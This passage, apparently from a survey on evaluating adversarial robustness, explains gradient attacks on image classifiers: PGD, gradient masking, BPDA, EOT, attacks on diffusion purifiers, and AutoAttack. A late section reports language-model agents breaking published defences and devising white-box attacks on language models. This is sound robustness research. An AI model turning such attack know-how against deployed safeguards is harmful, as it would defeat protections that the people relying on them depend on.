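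Many of these steps are provably useless. With a fixed step size, a pixel near the edge of its allowed range can alternate between 108 and 106 indefinitely. If the whole image returns to an earlier point, it has the same gradient and takes the same next step, so the search will loop without finding anything new. When Doldo and colleagues stopped each run at the first repeated point, they measured exactly the same robust accuracies as with the full 1,000 steps. This reduced the number of steps by about 90% or more on eight of the twelve models. On two CIFAR-100 models the reduction was under 2%, because most of the unsuccessful searches hadn't repeated a point after 1,000 steps.

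### Restarts

The attack can get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss, and a new random start may lead to a higher one. When the attack is run from several starts, an image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly in every run. On the leaderboard of *mnist challenge* (2017), the public contest to attack Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, one run of 100 steps reduced accuracy to 92.52%, and 50 runs reduced it to 89.62%.

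On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, restarts seem to matter much less. Doldo and colleagues allowed up to 500 steps per image and restarted from a new random point whenever the search began to loop. Across seven models, this changed robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points compared with a single run.

Random starts may also be less varied than they look. Antoniou and colleagues cite work by Tashiro and others suggesting that starting points with quite different pixels can produce nearly identical logits, so repeated runs end with similar results. To address this, Tashiro and others use the first few steps to push the logits in a random direction. On the MNIST leaderboard, PGD with this kind of start reduced accuracy to 88.13%.

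### Targeted attacks

The algorithm above is untargeted. To obtain a particular wrong label t, the attacker computes the loss with t in place of the true label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss on t. In step 6, only the label t now counts as a success. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) writes the targeted and untargeted versions as one update rule with a ± sign.

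Targeted attacks can be useful even when any error would do. Suppose the cat logit leads dog by 1.0 and frog by 1.2, and that some point in the ball closes the whole gap to frog, but no point closes more than 0.8 of the gap to dog. An untargeted search that pushes towards the runner-up will push towards dog and may fail, while a search that targets frog can succeed. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a quicker but often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong class in turn, which takes nine searches per image when there are ten classes.

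### Cross-entropy or margin

PGD needs a loss to climb, and cross-entropy is the obvious candidate because the classifier was probably trained on it. The main alternative is the Carlini–Wagner margin loss, which compares the true class with its strongest rival:

M(x, y) = max_{j≠y} zⱼ − z_y

The margin loss is negative when the predicted label is right and positive when it is wrong. For the cat picture with logits 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0, the margin loss is −1.0. Altering the picture changes the logits to 1.2, 1.5 and −1.0 and raises the loss to +0.3. Unlike the margin loss, cross-entropy has zero gradient when the classifier puts all its probability on the true class, which leaves the attacker with no direction to follow.

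Carlini and Wagner chose the margin loss after comparing seven objectives for targeted attacks on MNIST. With a random target, their search found adversarial examples at an average ℓ2 distance of 3.47 using the margin loss and 4.35 using cross-entropy. Their attack minimises the distance plus a constant times the loss. They explain that the cross-entropy gradient is tiny near the original image and grows very fast further out, so no single constant works well throughout the search. This explanation applies only partly to PGD, because PGD has no distance term to balance and its sign step is unaffected by the size of the gradient unless the gradient is exactly zero.

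For PGD, the evidence on whether cross-entropy or the margin loss makes a stronger attack is more mixed. On the MNIST leaderboard, cross-entropy is slightly stronger, with a robust accuracy of 89.62% after 50 restarts, against 89.71% for the margin loss. Antoniou and colleagues compared the losses on 25 defended models, using 100 steps and no restarts. The margin loss gave lower robust accuracy on 22 models and cross-entropy on two, with one tie. The largest gap was on a CIFAR-10 model that scored 66.7% under cross-entropy and 60.4% under the margin loss, so using the weaker loss can make a model's robust accuracy look about six points higher.

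Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss halfway through each run beat using either loss alone on all 25 models, by about one point on average for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet.

### A hundred thousand starts

PGD may not find the worst-case perturbation, because the loss of a deep network is not concave in the input. The loss can have many local maxima, and PGD could stop at a poor one. To study how serious this problem is in practice, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 10⁵ uniformly random points in the ball around a test image, continued each run until the loss stopped rising, and plotted the final losses. Their plots cover five example images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, for both ordinarily trained networks and networks trained on PGD examples.

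The loss rose in much the same way in each run and levelled off after a small number of steps. The final losses were tightly concentrated for each image and network, with no outliers, and were much lower for the PGD-trained networks.

The runs found more than one maximum. The ℓ2 distance between two end points was close to the expected distance between two random points in the ball, which is about ε√(2n/3) ≈ 1.4 for a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255. The angle between two of the perturbations was close to 90°, so an attacker who knows one learns almost nothing about the direction of another. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

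Some successful perturbations even had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, meaning they pointed slightly against the direction of the FGSM step.

### The first-order conjecture

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will find significantly better local maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD resists all first-order attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a cipher only has to withstand attackers with realistic computing power.

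Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated maxima with a much higher loss may exist, so the conjecture doesn't claim that PGD finds the true worst case. They argue only that gradient methods would have trouble finding such maxima. The conjecture is unproven and doesn't define "significantly". Even when the final losses for an image are close together, they can lie on either side of the decision boundary, so some runs fool the classifier and others don't. On the MNIST leaderboard, 50 restarts broke about 3% of the test images that a single run had not, even though concentrated losses might suggest that one run is enough.

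Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested the conjecture in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*. Their interval attack computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the network's output over a small region, uses the slope of those bounds to move towards a promising area, and then runs PGD from there. They repeated the experiment with 10⁵ starts on two MNIST images. PGD failed from every start, with losses concentrated between 0 and 1, as Mądry and colleagues had described, while the interval attack succeeded from more than 50,000 starts.

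So a narrow distribution of losses doesn't show that PGD has come near the maximum. Wang and colleagues chose the two images because the interval attack succeeded on them and PGD failed, so they show that such cases exist but not how common they are. It is also debatable whether the interval attack is first-order in the intended sense, since it follows the gradient of a bound over a region rather than the gradient of the loss at a point. On the leaderboard, the interval attack reduced accuracy to 88.42% at best, only 1.2 points below PGD with 50 restarts. The best attack overall, submitted in August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%.

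*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) provides a cleaner counterexample. Its attack starts at a distant image that the network already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary towards the original, using ordinary gradients of the difference between two classes' scores. On a PGD-trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, at the slightly larger budget of ε = 0.33, the attack reduced accuracy to 49.1%, while PGD reduced it to 60.1%. On an undefended ImageNet network with a tiny budget of 0.0006, accuracy was 37.0% under the new attack and 51.0% under PGD. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, however, the two attacks were almost equal, at 57.0% and 57.1%. All comparisons used 1,000 images and settings tuned for each attack.

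How well PGD does on a network may depend partly on how far the misclassified region reaches into the ball. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used an exact method to find the smallest perturbation that changes each image's label, then checked whether PGD also found an adversarial example. It nearly always did when the smallest perturbation was well below ε, but its success rate fell sharply as that size approached ε. In such cases the misclassified region may only just reach into the ball, so a search can easily miss it. Tjeng et al. warn that someone could train a network to have most of its adversarial examples close to ε, and it would look robust to PGD without being so.

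Attacks that don't follow gradients have also found examples that PGD missed. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) reports robust accuracies similar to those under PGD for some ReLU networks and significantly lower for others. This confirms that the better maxima exist but doesn't contradict the conjecture, which covers only gradient attacks.

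The conjecture is false as a universal claim, but it has held up fairly well as a rule of thumb for networks trained on PGD examples. Doldo and colleagues found that plain PGD with 1,000 steps came within one percentage point of AutoAttack's robust accuracy on four of five ImageNet models and within three points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, however, the gap could approach seven points.

### Attack paths on Fashion-MNIST

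Robust accuracy measures only whether attacks succeed. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) asked whether an attack's path also carries information about robustness. Durgule trained three small networks, each with two convolutional layers, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. One network had ordinary training, and the other two were trained on PGD examples, one at ε = 0.1 and one at ε = 0.2. Durgule measured robust accuracy with 20 attack steps and three restarts.

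| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD at ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| PGD at ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

For each model, Durgule then ran PGD once on each of 3,000 correctly classified images and recorded the loss at each step, the cosine similarity between successive gradients (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles), and the first step at which the predicted label was wrong.

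In attacks at ε = 0.1, the loss curves of the two PGD-trained models were almost the same, with mean final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. This is expected, because the two models are about equally robust at that ε. Durgule compares these curves with the 60-point gap in the models' robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 and concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness. The comparison shows only that loss curves at one ε can fail to predict robustness at a larger one.

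Durgule finds that the number of steps to failure separates the models best. This is partly true by construction, because the share of images that never fail within 20 steps is the robust accuracy of a single run, measured over the images that the model classifies correctly before the attack. Based on the accuracies in the table, that share should be at least 85% for the model trained at ε = 0.1 and at least 89% for the one trained at ε = 0.2, so it separates them only slightly.

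The gradient directions are better evidence for the paper's title. At the first step, successive gradients had a mean cosine similarity of 0.76 in the model trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 in the model trained at ε = 0.2. PGD turned sharply in the ε = 0.2 model while keeping a steady direction in the ε = 0.1 model, yet the models' robust accuracies at this attack budget differ by just over two percentage points. This is a single counterexample from one small architecture and one dataset, but it shows that a smooth attack path doesn't necessarily mean a weaker or a stronger model.

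## When a gradient attack overstates robustness

PGD is a fairly reliable test of networks trained on PGD examples. But against some other defences it finds almost no adversarial examples, although nearly every image has one in the ℓ∞ ball. This happens when the model's gradients are useless to an attacker, which researchers call gradient masking.

Suppose a defence rounds every input value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But an attacker who raises a value from 0.64 to 0.66 still changes the classifier's input from 0.6 to 0.7.

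Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. They distinguish shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients, and describe how to circumvent each.

### Shattered gradients

A defence shatters gradients if one of its steps has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every threshold the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Adding 8/255 brings it to 0.69, which has the same code. Adding 8/255 to 0.68 takes it past the threshold at 0.7 and flips one entry. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it doesn't exist.

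The defence's proposers knew that ordinary PGD couldn't handle discrete codes, so they wrote an attack that could. Under this attack, a CIFAR-10 network had 50% robust accuracy at ε = 0.031.

Athalye and colleagues used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) instead. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which works out the network's output, and a backward pass, which multiplies the derivatives of the steps in reverse order. BPDA keeps the real defence in the forward pass and puts a smooth stand-in for the awkward step in the backward pass only. For entry k of an l-level thermometer code, the stand-in is

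min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

which is zero below the threshold and has a slope of 1 above it. Rounding it up gives the true code. With this change, the attack cut accuracy from 50% to 0%.

Often the stand-in can be even simpler. JPEG compression returns an image close to the one it received, and so do many defences that try to clean the input. If g is such a step, then g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat its derivative as 1:

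∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

These gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. The forward pass still has to be exact. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both passes, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against PixelDefend.

### Stochastic gradients

Another defence resizes a 299 × 299 ImageNet photograph to a random size of up to 330 pixels and pads it at a random position to 331 × 331. This gives 12,528 possible versions of each image, and a gradient computed for one version may be wrong for the next. The paper that proposed this defence measured 32.8% accuracy under an attack on a small fixed set of versions, and dismissed an attack over many more as "computationally impossible".

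Expectation over transformation (EOT) makes it possible. The attacker maximises the average loss over the random transformations t, and because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y)]

it is enough to draw a few transformations at each step and average their gradients. The attacker never has to go through all 12,528. Since PGD uses only the sign of each entry, the average just has to get most signs right. Suppose that the gradient at one pixel has a mean of 0.1 over the random draws and a standard deviation of 0.3, with a roughly normal distribution. A single draw then has the wrong sign 37% of the time, an average of ten draws 15% of the time, and an average of 100 almost never.

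EOT reduced accuracy under random resizing from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten random versions of an image. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off neurons, and its proposers had tested it with a single gradient step. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to 0% when the attack averaged gradients over ten draws per step.

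### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some defences run a long loop on the image before they classify it. The backward pass multiplies together the derivatives of every round of the loop, so if each of 100 rounds shrinks the gradient by a factor of 0.9, about 0.00003 of it remains. A factor of 1.1 makes it almost 14,000 times larger. (Gradients can also vanish without a loop, if the logits are very large.)

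Defense-GAN has a loop of this kind. Its generator G is a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic digit. Given an image, Defense-GAN searches by gradient descent for the z that makes G(z) most similar to the image, then classifies G(z) instead of the original.

Reparameterisation lets the attacker avoid differentiating through the loop. The attacker writes the adversarial image as x′ = h(z), choosing h so that the defence g does not change the image, meaning g(h(z)) = h(z). The output f(g(h(z))) then equals f(h(z)), whose gradient with respect to z can be computed directly. For Defense-GAN, h is the generator G. Athalye and colleagues found misclassified images of the form G(z) close to the original MNIST digits, so a perfect version of the defence would have 0% accuracy.

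The real Defense-GAN's search doesn't quite return to the image it started from, and this error was enough to spoil the attack. BPDA did better but succeeded on only 45% of the digits, so some of Defense-GAN's measured robustness came from that error.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 whose white-box robustness was claimed but not proven, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partly, under each paper's original threat model.

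| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy its proposers reported | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations such as JPEG and image quilting | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
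| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

The input transformations faced an ℓ2 budget and cascade adversarial training an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015. The other rows use ε = 0.031.

Thermometer encoding made adversarial training less effective. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained without the encoding kept 47% accuracy under attack, while the network trained with it kept 30%. The encoded network had trained on examples from the weak attack used by the encoding's proposers, and it hadn't learned to resist stronger attacks.

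The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients, Mądry and colleagues' network and cascade adversarial training, both train on adversarial examples. Such training doesn't rule out masking, though. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of robustness testing, cites work by Li and others on TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training that can mask gradients at certain batch sizes and learning rates.

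### Warning signs and checklists

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a researcher suspect masked gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points in the ball, finds adversarial examples where the gradient search found none.
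- A much larger ε doesn't raise the success rate.

In each case an attack does worse than it should, given the attacker's advantages. Sometimes the evidence is in the original paper. In the thermometer encoding paper, the defense combined with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial images transferred from another network.

Passing all five tests is much weaker evidence than failing one. For example, random sampling would not have revealed the problem on the two MNIST images where PGD failed from every start but the interval attack succeeded.

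In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues include tests like these in a longer checklist. They ask researchers to state a precise threat model, plot accuracy against budget, check that the attack has converged, try gradient-free and transfer attacks, and release their code and trained models. Above all, they ask for an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence.

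An evaluation can include an adaptive attack and still overstate robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the original evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. They conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated and need careful tuning to each defence. Knowing that researchers tried an adaptive attack therefore doesn't tell readers how strong it was, and the people who run it usually hope it will fail.

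### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models are best known as image generators. They learn to remove noise from a picture in small steps, and a defence can use this ability to clean an image before classifying it. It first mixes the image with random noise, to drown out the attacker's perturbation:

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

where α is between 0 and 1, and a smaller α means more noise. The model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result. DiffPure, the best-known defence of this type, originally reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a figure that *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) sets against later, lower estimates.

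DiffPure combines two of the older difficulties for gradient attacks, randomness and a long loop. BPDA with the identity in place of the purifier g doesn't help much either, because it assumes that g(x) ≈ x. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that blurring and JPEG compression leave clean images nearly unchanged, but diffusion models alter their structure, so the assumption fails for diffusion purifiers.

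Computing exact gradients is possible but takes a lot of computation. Storing everything the backward pass needs from dozens of denoising steps takes too much memory, so attackers use checkpointing, which keeps only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest when needed. *ADBM* (2024) combined checkpointing with PGD and many EOT samples, and measured 45.83% for DiffPure. In *Keep It Real* (2025), attacking a purifier with just nine steps occupied two A100 GPUs for two days.

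Measured robustness also depends on what counts as a successful attack. The purifier adds fresh noise every time, so the classifier may get the same image right on one submission and wrong on the next. Early evaluations purified the final adversarial image once. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) purified it ten times and counted the attack as successful if any of the ten copies fooled the classifier. This test is severe because if each copy has a 20% chance of an error, at least one of ten will be wrong 89% of the time.

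*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports results under several such rules. The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The classifiers and test images vary somewhat between rows.

| Evaluation | The attack succeeds if it fools | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | the only copy | 70.64% |
| *DiffBreak* | the only copy | 48.05% |
| *DiffBreak* | the majority vote of ten copies | 39.45% |
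| *DiffHammer* | any of ten copies | 22.66% |
| *DiffBreak* | any of ten copies | 17.19% |

The first two rows use the same counting rule, so the stricter ten-copy rule can't explain the fall of more than 20 points between them. It does explain part of the drop in the lower rows, since DiffPure's accuracy under that rule in *DiffHammer* was only 76.56% before any attack. Which row matters depends on the threat model. Someone trying to get past a login can benefit from one success in ten, while a defender who takes a majority vote loses much less accuracy but needs ten times the computation.

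*DiffHammer* and *DiffBreak* disagree about why earlier attacks did poorly. *DiffHammer* attributes this to EOT, which averages gradients over randomly purified copies of the input. If raising a pixel fools half of the copies and lowering it fools the other half, the average gradient is close to zero, even though either change would fool half of them. The *DiffHammer* attack looks for the largest group of copies that share a weakness and gives their gradients more weight.

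Kassis and colleagues attribute more of the overstated robustness to programming errors. In one widely used library, rounding could make the backward pass evaluate the denoising network at slightly different times from the forward pass. Earlier attacks also averaged too few random draws. Kassis and colleagues argue that an attacker with accurate gradients doesn't need a special method. The denoiser is supposed to return any image to the distribution of natural images, but it is also a neural network, and an ordinary gradient attack can steer it towards images that the classifier gets wrong.

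The results of Kassis and colleagues mostly support their position. Once both attacks used corrected gradients, the selective attack fooled DiffPure with majority voting on only three more images out of 256 than the plain attack did, and it did clearly worse than the plain attack against GDMP, a similar purifier. But when an error on any of ten copies counted as a success, the selective attack cut DiffPure's accuracy to 10.16%, against 17.19% for the plain attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to random variation, but this one is 18 images out of 256, which is rather large for that.

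The clearest case of a masked gradient that Kassis and colleagues report is MimicDiffusion. This defence starts from pure noise and uses the input image only to guide the denoising, so the attacker's gradient has to pass through the guidance. That requires second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. The original evaluation reported 92.67% robust accuracy. After restoring the missing gradients, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% under majority voting and 2.73% when a single misclassified copy counted as a successful attack.

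They also built an attack that changes broad areas of the image smoothly. DiffPure and GDMP kept at most 3.13% accuracy against it, even with majority voting. The attack limits a measure of perceptual similarity instead of the ℓ∞ norm, so this result doesn't refute an ℓ∞ claim. *TARO* (2026) proposes a newer purifier and reports that it withstands this attack substantially better.

Purification can even weaken a classifier that was already robust. *DiffHammer* put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 60.0% robust accuracy. The purified network's accuracy under the strongest attack was 51.75%, averaged over ten copies.

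### Language-model agents as attackers

Breaking a defence takes an expert's time, so *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language-model agents, which write and run code over many steps, can do it instead. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defences and another 24 from a Google teaching course, whose creators had rewritten the code to make it easy to analyse. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered copies of the images within the usual ℓ∞ budget. The defence counts as broken if robust accuracy falls below half of clean accuracy.

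Even a perfect attacker might not score 100% on this measure. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept slightly more than half of its clean accuracy after twenty PGD steps, so it would not count as broken.

In the March 2025 version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 21% of the real defences, the most of any model tested, and 54% of the teaching set. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching set but only 13% of the real defences, so success on the teaching set was a poor guide to success on real defences.

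The agent worked in stages. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable, carried out a useful FGSM step on 13 and completed a PGD attack on 11. The biggest loss, 20 defences, came at the first stage, when the agent had to get other people's code to work. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an outdated software library, because they kept calling functions that it doesn't have.

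Obfuscated gradients caused problems later. In one case, the model replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels. This has the form of BPDA, but the substitute gradient is unrelated to the step it replaces. When PGD ran but made no progress for reasons like this, the model never found the right fix. Giving agents the paper showing how a defence had already been broken didn't help significantly either.

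In the final version of their paper (July 2025), Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the teaching set, while their strongest ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87%. Those models are now several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed existing attacks. Tramèr and colleagues may still be right that no fixed procedure can replace an adaptive attack, but an agent that reads the defence's code and revises its attack isn't a fixed procedure.

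## Standard attack suites, leaderboards and certified bounds

Adaptive attacks give the most trustworthy results, but each one takes an expert's time and differs from the last, so they are a poor way to rank many defences. Ranking requires a test that runs the same way on every model. In 2020, Croce and Hein proposed such a test, AutoAttack, which is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to choose. Two are versions of PGD with different losses, one looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and one uses no gradients. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

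### Auto-PGD

Plain PGD keeps the same step size throughout, whether or not the loss is still rising and however many steps remain. Auto-PGD starts with a step size η of 2ε, the full width of the ball, and halves it when progress slows. It also adds momentum, so that each move keeps part of the previous one. If P stands for clipping to the ball and the valid pixel range, and g is the gradient at the current point x⁽ᵏ⁾, the update is

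z = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(g))

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + 0.75 (z − x⁽ᵏ⁾) + 0.25 (x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾))

Suppose η is 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, a pixel value has just risen from 100 to 104, and its gradient now turns negative. Plain PGD would return the value to 100, while Auto-PGD would move it to 104 − 3 + 1 = 102.

The attack reviews its step size at fixed checkpoints, which in a run of 100 steps fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η if either of these conditions holds:

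- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
- The attack did not halve η at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the search restarts from the point with the highest loss so far. At a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255 and can't reach the customary 2/255 before step 57. The early part of the run therefore explores the whole ball, and the later part refines the best point. A longer run spaces the checkpoints proportionally further apart, so its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

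Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models, using the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but the average gain was small. It reduced average robust accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the PGD version that most often did best. Its main benefit is that it doesn't need a step size tuned for each model. Changing the loss made a much larger difference. With the loss described below, Auto-PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 48.53%.

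### The scale of the logits

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by the same positive number never changes a predicted label, but it can defeat an attack that uses cross-entropy. For the cat picture with logits 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0, the coefficients in the loss gradient were −0.295, +0.259 and +0.035. Multiplying these logits by 1,000 makes the dog probability about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers most networks use. The computer stores the cat probability as exactly 1 and the others as exactly 0. All three coefficients are then zero, and so is the sign of the gradient.

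Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and others. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD on each version. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to give a much more accurate estimate, although every version of the network makes the same predictions. On the full test set, the original network kept 79.67% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, close to its clean accuracy of 81.30%, but only 40.22% under AutoAttack. (Atzmon and others had reported 43.17%, so this weakness of cross-entropy had not misled them.)

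The Carlini–Wagner margin loss avoids the softmax, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits, and extreme scaling could in principle mask its gradient too. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides that scale out:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃)

Here z_π₁ and z_π₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat picture the loss is −(2.0 − 1.0)/(2.0 + 1.0) = −0.33, and multiplying all the logits by 1,000 or adding 5 to each does not change it. When the altered picture has logits 1.2, 1.5 and −1.0, the loss is 0.3/2.5 = +0.12, and the positive sign means the predicted label is wrong. Across the models, the margin loss left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and at most 5 points lower.

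AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR, which replaces the strongest rival with a chosen wrong class t:

−(z_y − z_t) / (z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2)

The denominator includes the fourth-largest logit because, if it used only z_π₃ and t were the third-ranked class, the loss would be −1 everywhere and have zero gradient. The attack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits in turn. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this beat the untargeted version with five restarts in 35 of 36 tests. In one test, it cut robust accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%.

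### FAB and Square Attack

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced FAB, which searches for the nearest misclassified point instead of the point with the highest loss in a ball. At each step it approximates the boundary between the true class c and a rival l by a flat surface, whose ℓ∞ distance from the current point is |z_l − z_c| / ‖∇z_l − ∇z_c‖₁. If the logit for cat is 1.0 higher than the logit for dog and the denominator is 50, the boundary is about 0.02, or 5/255, away. FAB projects both the current point and the original image onto this surface, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections, which keeps the search close to the original. Once it finds a misclassified point, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original image and continues searching for a smaller perturbation. Multiplying the logits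 by a constant changes the numerator and denominator equally, so FAB avoids the scaling problem. Because it returns a distance for each image, one run also gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every ε.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses only the classifier's output scores, so gradient masking can't directly affect it. It starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted by +ε or −ε in every colour channel, because convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to such patterns. At each step, it then picks a square at a random position, adds either 2ε or −2ε to each of the square's colour channels, and clips the result to the ℓ∞ ball. Every value therefore stays exactly ε above or below its original, except where the limits of the pixel range prevent it. The attack keeps the change only if it reduces the true class's lead.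 The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, from 29 pixels wide to 4 with AutoAttack's settings on a CIFAR-10 image.

The full suite runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy loss, targeted Auto-PGD and targeted FAB against nine classes each, and Square Attack for 5,000 queries. Each gradient attack takes 100 steps per run. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, after a total of 1,900 gradient-attack steps and 5,000 queries.

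### Fifty defences under one test

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from recent leading conferences. They found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported on 48 of 49 deterministic models. The drop was more than 10 percentage points on 13 models and more than 30 on 8. On the remaining model, AutoAttack's estimate was 0.03 points higher than that of the original evaluation, which had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

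The table names some of these models after their proposers. The MNIST model uses ε = 0.3, Xiao's uses 0.031, and the others use 8/255.

| Defence | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taghanaki and others (MNIST) | 64.25% | 30.50% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Pang and others, without adversarial training | 31.4% | 89.48% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Mustafa and others | 32.32% | 8.16% | 33.91% | 0.28% |
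| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.62% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.40% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Xiao and others | 52.4% | 39.99% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Mądry and others | 47.04% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

Some defences lost all their robustness, while others kept some, but much less than they had seemed to have. Wang and Zhang's network had seemed about 20 points more robust than Mądry's but turned out to be 17 points less robust. The best models in the test all used variations of adversarial training.

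No single attack would have been enough to evaluate every model. Compared with the best attack on the same model, cross-entropy Auto-PGD overestimated robust accuracy by up to 89 percentage points, Square Attack by up to 70 and FAB by up to 59. The targeted DLR attack always overestimated it by less than 12 points. It was usually the strongest of the four on photographs, but Square Attack was the strongest on all nine MNIST models, including the one that had withstood months of public attacks.

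For classifiers with random components, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and dropped FAB, whose solutions lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make them fail. All nine scores fell, seven of them by more than 10 points.

### The rules of RobustBench

RobustBench turned this test into a public leaderboard. To keep the scores reliable, Croce and colleagues exclude three types of classifier: those whose input gradients are generally zero, those with a random component, and those that run an optimisation loop before answering. These types correspond to the causes of obfuscated gradients, and each normally needs a hand-designed attack. Randomised classifiers also need a different definition of robust accuracy.

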